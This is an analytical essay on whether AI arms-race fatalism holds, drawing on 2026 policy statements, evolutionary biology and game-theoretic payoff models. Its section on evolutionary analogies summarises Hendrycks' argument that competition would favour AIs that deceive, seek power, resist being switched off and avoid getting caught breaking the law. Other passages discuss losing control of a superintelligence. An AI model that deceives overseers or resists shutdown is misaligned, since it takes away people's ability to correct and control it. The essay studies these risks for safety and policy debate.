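# Arms-race fatalism about AI, and the historical cases where rivals coordinated

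## What arms-race fatalism claims

Arms-race fatalism is the view that competition makes AI safety efforts futile, because if one side holds back, another just takes the lead. The rival can be a company or a country, and in American debate it is usually China. Many people who hold some version of this view think AI is very dangerous but don't believe the danger gives anyone a reason to slow down.

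In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the line as a sign of how far the idea of a race has taken hold. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). The fullest statement of this reasoning by a company leader is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he wrote, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and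 if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

None of these three men is completely fatalist. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the companies' fears as "a hoax", so he is not giving up on safety work he thinks is necessary. Johnson wanted the companies to sit down with Congress and find "the right balance". Amodei wrote in the same essay that research on understanding and steering AI models has a good chance of succeeding in time. Blunter versions circulate online. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists objections to slowing AI, including that it is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". The commentator Hunter Ash, who does not share the safety worries at all, wrote in 2026 that "we cannot get out of this arms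 race even if we wanted to". The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash at length to disagree.

### The vocabulary

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its capabilities in response to the other's build-up. Grace, writing in TIME in May 2023, described the classic case, in which two enemies both spend money on weapons, neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer. This can happen even if neither wants a war. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so both arm. Law professors Arbel and Tokson worry in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that talk of an AI race sets off a security dilemma, since each country reads the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and invests more.

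Restraint means choosing, alone or by agreement, to limit, delay or not build a capability that one could pursue. Arms control is any agreement or shared practice by which rivals limit, reduce or make safer the weapons they hold against each other. This includes practices that make accidents less likely, even if they remove no weapons. Verification is how each party checks that the others keep an agreement. It is an obvious problem for AI, which, as Rendall and colleagues observe, cannot be counted as readily as planes and missiles can.

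Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. Many researchers think the step from one to the other could be short, because AI that can do AI research would help build its successors. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. If superintelligence confers one, the race to build it will have a winner, and perhaps only one chance to win, unlike Grace's classic arms race, in which nobody gets ahead.

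### The argument in five steps

People seldom write the fatalist argument out in full. Written out, it runs:

1. Each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does.
2. The rival is racing or will race anyway.
3. No agreement to hold back can be reached, checked and kept.
4. So holding back alone only changes who is first.
5. So safety work is futile.

Step 1 holds only if racing is better than holding back, whether or not the rival races. If the rival races, racing must be better than falling behind. Vice President Vance gave a reason to think so when he warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", one of several such remarks that Arbel and Tokson collect. Racing must still be better if the rival holds back, which is harder to believe if the AI might turn on whoever builds it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that, at least for military AI, the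 risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI whose goals differ from the ones people meant to give it. Step 1 is doubtful if he is wrong, or if the advantage from winning is small or short-lived. Rendall and colleagues mention the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead.

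Step 2 is the claim that one particular rival will race "anyway", meaning regardless of what one's own country does. If Beijing sped up only because Washington did, both countries would be racing, but the step would be false in the sense the argument needs, because American restraint would slow China as well.

Step 3 holds if rivals fail to sign an agreement, fail to check it or fail to keep it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stressed the difficulty of keeping one. He wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because any party could break out of it and race ahead to superintelligence, and would fear that the others were about to. Amodei in January doubted that the parties would even sign, since nobody could enforce the deal. But step 3 is also hard to defend because it covers agreements of every kind. An agreed six-month delay, or a limit on one especially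 dangerous use, would be as much an exception as a worldwide ban.

Step 4 does not quite follow from what comes before. There are ways to slow a rival without the rival's consent, and Amodei's essay proposes one: deny autocracies the chips and chip-making equipment they need, and so gain a few years' buffer that democracies can "spend" on building more carefully. If that works, step 3 can be true and step 4 false. The step also depends on the rival keeping its pace when the leader slows. Arbel and Tokson give a reason for doubt. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI had kept quiet about its methods, but the release itself told everyone that the approach worked. To the extent that followers live off the leader in this way, a leader who slows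 down slows them too. (Chip-making machines and stealth aircraft are the counterexamples Arbel and Tokson concede: there, leads have lasted for decades.)

The largest jump in the argument is the last, from "holding back alone is useless" to "safety work is futile". Safety work includes restraint, but also testing, monitoring, and research on how to make AI do what its makers intend. The conclusion requires a further claim, either that safety work helps only by slowing development or that it slows a racer too much to stay competitive. Steps 1 to 4 establish neither, and a racer has selfish reasons to want an AI that obeys. The fatalist's best answer is that racers will want such research but skip it under pressure. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes how that might happen, in a predicament it calls the "suicide region". Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology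 is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first, and the result is "the necessity to launch an unfinished, unsafe AGI system".

### Four views that are easily mistaken for it

Quite a few people sound like fatalists and aren't. Four positions in particular share some of the five steps and part company at others.

| View | Step 1: racing always pays | Step 2: the rival races anyway | Step 3: no agreement works | Step 4: restraint alone only changes who is first | Step 5: safety work is futile |
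|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Race in order to win | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts, and cares greatly who is first | rejects |
| An agreement is desirable but unlikely | leaves open | mostly accepts | rejects | mostly accepts | rejects |
| All technology is inevitable | leaves open | leaves open | accepts for permanent bans | rejects, if delay is possible | rejects, if delay is possible |
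| Slow down only if others do | depends on the motive | leaves open | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of someone who wants his own side to race to win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens in the same spirit, with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This view is more optimistic than fatalism. It requires three extra beliefs, which the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes: that AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, and that the United States can get it first. A fatalist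 can doubt that any winner would use the advantage for good. Aschenbrenner also sees a use for safety work, since he thinks a healthy lead gives the leader time to do it.

Someone can think an agreement is unlikely and still think it is worth pursuing. In a post of 6 December 2026, Amodei put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. Someone who gives a treaty one chance in twenty, and thinks it might avert a catastrophe, has a good reason to work for it, while someone who gives it no chance has no reason to try. That is much of the practical difference between pessimism and fatalism, and people easily slip from one to the other because "it won't happen"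 and "it can't happen" sound alike in conversation.

Fatalism can also mean the belief that all technology is inevitable. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes "a collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if something can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. Amodei wrote similarly in his January essay that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". This belief doesn't specify a date or require rivals, since one persistent inventor would be enough. Martin infers that an indefinite pause is impractical, then describes the companies' hope of slowing development just enough to get the guardrails right first. Someone who thinks a technology is inevitable can still accept that restraint might delay it by ten years, which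 an arms-race fatalist must deny.

The remaining group would slow down only if others did. Martin reports that the AI companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. None of them wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. They accept step 4 and conclude that they need an agreement, so they must think step 3 false. Whether they accept step 1, that racing is better whatever the other does, depends on what they would do once they had the assurance. A company that would then gladly keep its word rejects step 1, while one that would cheat if it could accepts it and wants an enforceable agreement that binds it as well as its competitors.

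Outsiders can't easily tell whether such an offer is sincere, since a speaker who is sure that rivals won't slow down can safely say "we will if they will". These offers have met suspicion in both the United States and China. Garekar reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told companies that were frightened of their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That advice makes sense only if slowing down alone does some good, which a fatalist denies. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who think the American advocates and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China.

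These positions are close enough that one person can move among them within a year. In January Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop. By September he was calling for a joint slowdown and negotiations with those states. In December he opposed an American pause without China but urged an attempt at a joint one.

### Companies and states

The "rivals" in the five steps can be companies in one country or states, and the argument is much weaker for companies. A government can bind all the companies on its territory at once, so none of them falls behind by obeying. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law, because the United States had no safety law specific to AI. The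 ban was brief and improvised, but it shows that a government can stop an AI company. Even in January, when he was most pessimistic about states, Amodei treated the race among companies in democracies as manageable; he thought industry standards and regulation under a common legal framework would be enough.

The main obstacle at home is a lack of political will. Amodei complained that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest measures struggle to pass. Martin points to investors, noting that in September Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell the week their chiefs called for a slowdown. These obstacles are serious, but legislatures have overcome similar ones in other industries, as Arbel and Tokson point out with prescription drugs and toxic chemicals.

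No higher authority can hold the United States and China to an agreement, so it lasts only as long as each prefers to keep it or fears how the other would respond to discovering a breach. Verification therefore matters far more between states than between companies that answer to the same regulator. States also have more to lose by coming second. A state could lose its independence to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, whereas a company loses revenue, and perhaps not much of it if customers switch between models as readily as Arbel and Tokson suggest.

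Politicians use the race between countries to argue against regulating companies. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Industry lobbyists defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws on the same ground. This argument extends fatalism about China to domestic rules. It depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that the rules would delay AI development by more than the country's lead can absorb. That assumption is false for a rule that requires a few weeks of testing when the lead is many months.

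### What would count as evidence

Because the steps make different sorts of claim, a fact that supports one may not support the next. The most common mistake is to cite the frantic pace of AI companies as proof that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, trying to get it in before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that every city is hauling doesn't show that hauling is wise, because that depends on what is in the horse. The relevant evidence for step 1 concerns payoffs: how likely the builders are to lose control of the AI, how bad that would be for them, and how long a lead lasts.

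Step 2 depends on intelligence about the rival's budgets, chips, and leaders' decisions, including what prompts those decisions. Sincere and well-informed people have been badly wrong about such things. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022, notes that American experts in the late 1950s believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. The official estimate in 1961 was that the Soviets had four, when the United States had about forty. The same error may be more likely with AI, since software is harder to inspect than missiles and, as the engineer Missy Cummings has argued, a country can fake progress in it fairly cheaply.

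History is the natural test of step 3. One agreement that bitter rivals reached, checked and kept is enough to refute the claim that such agreements are impossible in general, though it takes a further argument to show that AI resembles that case. Testing step 4 requires measuring how quickly followers catch up and, more importantly, what they do when the leader slows, which is much harder to observe because leaders so rarely slow. Testing step 5 requires finding out whether companies under competitive pressure adopt safety work, how much it delays them, and whether it makes their systems behave any better.

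## Predators, prey and other analogies from evolution

People who think no rival can safely stop racing sometimes appeal to evolution, but the biology is more complicated than they suggest, and a good deal of it supports the opposite view. In their account, foxes and rabbits have made each other faster for millions of years, and a species that stopped getting faster would have died out. If all competition worked like this, step 1 of the fatalist argument (racing is always advantageous) and step 3 (no agreement can hold) would be close to laws of nature.

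### The Red Queen and the fox's dinner

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how long groups of related organisms had survived in the fossil record. Within most groups, old species died out about as often as young ones. Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen's Red Queen Hypothesis*, puts the pattern as an equation. If N₀ species exist at the start and die out at a constant rate k per million years, the number left after t million years is

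N(t) = N₀e^(−kt)

If k is 0.1, half the species go extinct within about seven million years, and half of the remainder in the next seven. A species that has already lasted twenty million years has no better prospects than a new one, which is surprising if evolution keeps making species fitter.

Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are evolving too. When one improves, its neighbours are worse off, and on average the gains cancel out. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. According to *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010), later writers mostly forgot that the original paper was about extinction. Reading the Red Queen as "run or die" fits poorly with Van Valen's data, in which old lineages died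 out at the same rate as new ones.

Other biologists dispute both the pattern and the explanation. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, argue that species can cooperate in ways that increase the supply of resources, so one species' gain need not be another's loss. In their three-species game, all three species adapt continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes.

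The idea of an evolutionary arms race comes from Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation, and so on, possibly in a runaway escalation. Dawkins and Krebs also asked which side would get ahead. Their answer, the life-dinner principle, is borrowed from Aesop. The rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. The political counterpart is the idea that a country that believes its survival is at stake will get ahead of one that only wants to be rich.

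The principle went without much formal testing for 45 years. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, then worked out when selection really is stronger on the prey. Suppose each of N_y predators makes a attacks per unit of time on N_x prey, and a fraction p of the attacks succeed. Let μ_x and μ_y be the death rates of prey and predators from other causes, and let b measure how easily a predator starves. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

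b < (ap)² × (N_y/N_x) × (μ_y/μ_x)

With one attack per unit of time, half of them successful, and equal death rates, b must be below 0.25 when there are as many foxes as rabbits and below 0.025 when there are ten rabbits per fox. Predators are usually rare, so most rabbits seldom meet one. The pressure on rabbits to get faster can therefore be weaker than the pressure on foxes, even though each meeting matters more to the rabbit.

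*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) lists three ways an evolutionary arms race can stop: the two sides reach a stable balance, one dies out, or extreme traits become so burdensome that both sides de-escalate. In one experiment it describes, bacteria for a long time became more resistant to a virus while the virus became more infectious, until the mounting disadvantages of resistance slowed the bacteria down. After that, different types came and went without either side getting stronger overall. In nutrient-poor soil, where resistance is a greater disadvantage, the same pair never had an arms race. Dawkins and Krebs concluded that ordinary natural selection can produce a runaway process that "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage" (quoted in Evilutionary Biologist's *This Week's Citation Classic*, 2008).

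### What the predator-prey equations describe

The best-known mathematics of predators and prey doesn't describe an arms race at all. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at it independently in the 1920s, Volterra because a marine biologist had noticed that predatory fish made up more of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when people fished less. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

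dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α, and predators eat them at a rate proportional to xy, with constant β. Predators die at rate γ and produce offspring at a rate also proportional to xy, with constant δ. Both populations stay constant only if x = γ/δ and y = α/β, or if both are zero.

With α = 1.1, β = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, the populations balance at 4 rabbits and 2.75 foxes per square kilometre. If there are ten of each at the start, there are too many foxes and the rabbits crash. The foxes starve once there are fewer than 4 rabbits, and the rabbits recover once there are fewer than 2.75 foxes. When the rabbits pass 4, the foxes multiply again.

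The cycle neither grows nor fades, because the quantity

V = δx − γ ln x + βy − α ln y

never changes. Its rate of change is (δx − γ)(α − βy) + (βy − α)(δx − γ), and the two terms cancel. V is lowest at the balance point and rises in every direction away from it, so each higher value of V corresponds to a closed loop, and the populations go round and round it.

The equations produce cycles in population sizes, without endless escalation. But they don't refute escalation, because they hold the four rates constant, so the foxes in the model never get faster. To find out whether speed or weaponry escalates, we need evidence about traits, like the bacteria experiment.

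### Two ways to apply evolution to AI

The simpler version of the analogy compares the rivals to animals, and it appears mostly in conversation and on blogs. Kannar, in *The Red Queen Runs, The Red King Waits*, explains the fox and the rabbit, then describes nations sprinting to preserve their GDP and companies accelerating to defend their market share. Kannar isn't a fatalist, and wants some people to slow the pace on purpose. The comparison is older than the AI race. Joyce (2016), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, examines the build-up of nuclear weapons alongside arms races in evolution.

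In the other version, the AIs are the organisms, and companies and armies are the environment that selects them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, trace this idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". They also quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought natural selection would favour AIs that put their own survival first unless people programmed them correctly.

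Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, worked the idea out most fully in 2023. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks argues that a company whose AI obeys the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one whose AI obeys "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will tend to do better. Companies that have people check every decision lose to companies that don't. Over many rounds, he expects the most widespread AIs to be deceptive, inclined to seek power and hard to switch off, even though nobody meant to build them that way. A few careful developers making safe systems wouldn't prevent this, because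 the others would outcompete them.

That last claim is nearly the same as steps 4 and 5 of the fatalist argument, but Hendrycks draws a different conclusion from it. He proposes working on AIs' motivations, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks conflates two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover both wolves and spaniels, but people decide which spaniels breed. Selection without human control usually favours selfishness, whereas breeders have often favoured meekness and obedience, and dogs that attack people may be killed before they can breed. They argue that AI is still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to build, release or scrap. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went "feral" and began copying themselves and competing without human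 control.

They also argue that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines competed for passengers, and flying became much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although early critics had expected competition to lower its safety standards.

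In these cases buyers wanted safety and could tell when they weren't getting it, and regulators and courts punished failures. This is less reassuring for military AI, where the buyer may want lethality above all. Boudry and Friederich concede this, noting that people also bred dogs to fight and that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". They also admit that AI can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand it much less well. Their reply refutes the claim that competition by itself breeds selfish machines, but a fatalist can accept that and still argue that developers in a hurry will build machines carelessly.

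### Technologies that countries gave up

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account of how competition selects technologies in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies can adopt or refuse technologies for many reasons, but those whose choices leave them weaker or poorer tend to lose wars or markets, or to copy their rivals. Over long periods and across many societies, the surviving arrangements are therefore those that bring military and economic power. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. The theory leaves a lot of freedom to a particular country in a particular decade, which is the scale on which people make decisions about AI.

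The famous test is Japan, where Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543 and armies were using them by the thousand within decades. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in the early 1600s, restricted gunmaking, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave guns up, since villagers kept many for hunting. The shoguns also had no rival at home and little contact abroad, and when American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had to catch up quickly. Dafoe's account predicts this outcome, but a delay of two hundred years hardly seems futile.

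In 1964, in the middle of the Cold War, the United States successfully tested a nuclear-powered engine for a missile that could fly enormous distances at low altitude. It cancelled the project the same year, though no treaty required it to. Ballistic missiles could do the job, and some officials worried about provoking the Soviet Union into building its own version. The restraint lasted half a century, until Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018.

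Civilian cases are easier to find. Decades after American farmers took up genetically modified crops, most European countries grow almost none, and subsidies and tariffs have reduced the competition. No treaty binding the United States or China forbids human cloning, yet neither has pursued it. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

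A fatalist can fairly object that none of these technologies promised anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. Countries gave them up when they had a substitute, were sheltered from competition, or had little to gain. But the cases do refute the general rule that someone always builds whatever confers an advantage, and arguments about AI often rely on that rule.

### Foxes cannot negotiate

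Natural selection also has no foresight. Brockhurst and colleagues describe genes that harm the animals carrying them but still spread, because they prevent the formation of sperm or eggs that lack them. Unlike those animals, governments and companies can see a danger coming, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. But if step 1 is true, they will race even when they see the danger.

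A bigger difference is that rivals in AI can communicate and bargain. A fox lives by eating rabbits, so any deal that saved the rabbits would starve the fox. The United States and China do not need to destroy each other to survive, and both might prefer a joint slowdown to a race. They can propose one and send inspectors to check compliance. They can also cheat, so the comparison with wild animals partly holds for states, though not for companies that answer to one government.

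The analogy is most misleading about the danger each side creates for itself. Fast legs may use more of a rabbit's energy, but they won't kill the rabbit. If a country loses control of a superintelligence it has built, both it and its rival may be destroyed. The closest biological parallel is a parasite that wipes out its only host and dies with it. Natural selection does not reliably prevent that, which is a good reason not to leave the outcome of an AI race to competition.

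### Restraint without agreement

Evolution has also produced plenty of restraint without foresight or treaties. Corals and the algae inside them, for example, depend on each other. In such partnerships, the slower-evolving species can even get more of the benefits, which biologists call the Red King effect. McLean and colleagues note that the effect reverses between enemies, where evolving faster is always an advantage.

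Rival animals also show restraint. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) begins with snakes that wrestle without using their fangs and mule deer that refuse to strike an opponent's exposed side. Biologists used to say this restraint was for the good of the species. But a male who fought without restraint and won would leave more offspring, and the old explanation doesn't show why such males don't take over.

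Maynard Smith and Price simulated thousands of contests between animals. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of injuring the opponent. "Hawks" always fought dangerously. "Mice" never did, and fled from anyone who did. "Retaliators" fought harmlessly unless the opponent escalated, and then hit back. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator gained an average of 29 points per contest and a Hawk lost an average of 18.1. No other strategy did better than retaliation in that population, so restraint was stable even if no animal acted for the good of the species. Mice did equally well, however, and could become more common by chance. Once they passed about 7 per cent of the population, testing opponents with an occasional dangerous move became advantageous.

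Without retaliation, restraint is only partial. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he invented the simpler Hawk-Dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when the names were in common use. Two animals contest a prize worth 2, and an injury costs 6. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove only displays, and retreats from a Hawk. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning or being injured, so they average (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Two Doves each win half the time, so they average 1.

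| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | −2 | 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p, and a Dove averages 1 − p. The mix is stable when these averages are equal, because otherwise the more successful type would spread. They are equal at p = 1/3, where everyone averages 2/3. Everyone would average 1 in a population of only Doves, but according to a review of Maynard Smith's book in the London Review of Books, selection can't maintain such a population because Hawks could invade it.

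This supports the fatalist on one point, that restraint is not stable just because it would be better for everyone. Maynard Smith and Price also found conditions in which all-out fighting wins. If a single dangerous move has a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, Hawk becomes stable, because the victim seldom gets to retaliate. The same happens if retreating unhurt is as bad as being injured, as it would be for an animal that fights only once in its life. A race to superintelligence would be like that if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage and the loser never got another chance.

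The smaller game can show the same thing. If the prize rises to 8 and the injury stays at 6, a Hawk averages 1 against another Hawk, while a Dove gets 0. Against a Dove, a Hawk gets 8 and another Dove gets 4. Playing Hawk is better whatever the other does, so everyone plays it and averages 1, though they could all have had 4 by playing Dove. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is step 1 of the fatalist argument. If the injury then rises to 20, because the fight might release something neither side can control, two Hawks average −6 and backing down from a Hawk is again the better choice. We can't learn from biology which of these games the AI race resembles.

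## When racing is the best reply to a rival

Which game the AI race resembles depends on the payoffs, and one of them is easy to overlook. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson of the British army wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money but otherwise be no worse off. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that Nicholson never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither country would build.

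Step 1 of the fatalist argument is that racing is better whatever the rival does, so testing it takes all four outcomes. Suppose they are worth this much to one country, and the same to its rival with the roles swapped:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

In either column, a country gets one more point by racing. So both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if these were the real payoffs, step 1 would be true.

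### Adding a chance of disaster

The table leaves out the danger that worries people about AI in the first place. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance q of a disaster worth −10 to both countries, such as losing control of a superintelligence. A country that races while its rival holds back now expects

4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q

Holding back would have given it 3. Racing therefore stops paying once q exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

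If the rival is racing, the danger exists anyway. Holding back is then worth 1 − 11q and racing 2 − 12q, so racing is better for any q short of certainty. With q at 10 per cent, the payoffs are:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −0.1 |
| Race | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them might leave to chase a rabbit. Step 1 is false in a stag hunt. The countries may still end up racing, but only because each expects the other to.

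The calculation so far assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Two are probably more dangerous in practice, since each has less time to be careful and either can make the fatal mistake. If r is the chance of disaster when both race, a joint race is worth 2 − 12r. With q still at 10 per cent, holding back against a racer is worth −0.1, so it is the better choice when r exceeds 17.5 per cent. Above that level, a country should hold back whatever its rival does, which is the opposite of step 1.

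### What the thresholds depend on

The 7 per cent figure comes from a simple formula. If racing alone is worth T, joint restraint is worth R and the disaster is worth −D, racing against a rival who holds back stops paying once

q > (T − R)/(T + D)

If the disaster is ten times worse, at −100, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. If the prize for racing alone is 20 instead of 4, because it brings a decisive strategic advantage, the threshold rises to 57 per cent. So people who agree about the chance of disaster can still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about the size of the prize.

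*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a version of this formula in which joint restraint is worth zero. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Hunter Ash had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%", which would be right if doom were no worse than winning is good.

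Many people in the field give estimates above these thresholds. Katja Grace reported in TIME that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But these estimates can't be used directly as q, because q is the danger that holding back would avoid, and the researchers were estimating the danger of building advanced AI at all. If a pause only delays the same risk by three years, it avoids very little, and someone who puts the chance of such an outcome at 20 per cent might have to use a q of 2 per cent.

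The payoffs also depend on who receives them. Grace pointed out that most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. So step 1 can be true for the head of a company but false for the company's country, in which case the country has a reason to regulate the company.

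The formula does not include how bad it is to come second, which fatalists stress, because a country can't come second to a rival that holds back. But the fear of losing does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. In the table with q at 10 per cent, a country should hold back if it is at least 69 per cent sure that its rival will. If coming second is worth −5 instead of 1, and a joint race, which either side might lose, is worth −1 instead of 2, the country must be 90 per cent sure. The chance of disaster that would make it hold back against a rival it knows will race also rises, from 17.5 to 50 per cent.

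### Leaders and followers

Real rivals are seldom evenly matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a country should pause if its chance of winning depends on its lead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. A country that pauses loses speed but can still reach superintelligence first, so pausing in this model means developing carefully rather than stopping for good.

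Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a winner-take-all race, and a lead makes a moderate difference to who wins. Under the formulas, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses once the catastrophe is about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, and the best reply even to one that races once it is about 2.2 times as bad. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by doing what the other does.

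The result changes if one country is well ahead, with an 82 per cent chance of winning when both do the same thing. The leader should then pause even if the follower races, as long as the catastrophe is at least 0.15 times as bad as winning is good, because the leader would probably still win. The follower should race even if the leader pauses, unless the catastrophe is at least 1.9 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these thresholds "Subversion". In that range, racing isn't the best policy for the United States if it is the leader, but pausing won't persuade a follower that cares less about the danger to do the same.

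In December 2025, the RAND Corporation published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which models a race between two countries. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk, but neither can stop. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of coming first.

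Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from this is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is below 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 2, they can also settle on the baseline pace, which both prefer. So despite its title, the RAND report shows only that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think the advantage of being first outweighs the danger. The model also assumes that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one, which rules out the case where a country should hold back when its rival accelerates.

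### Playing more than once

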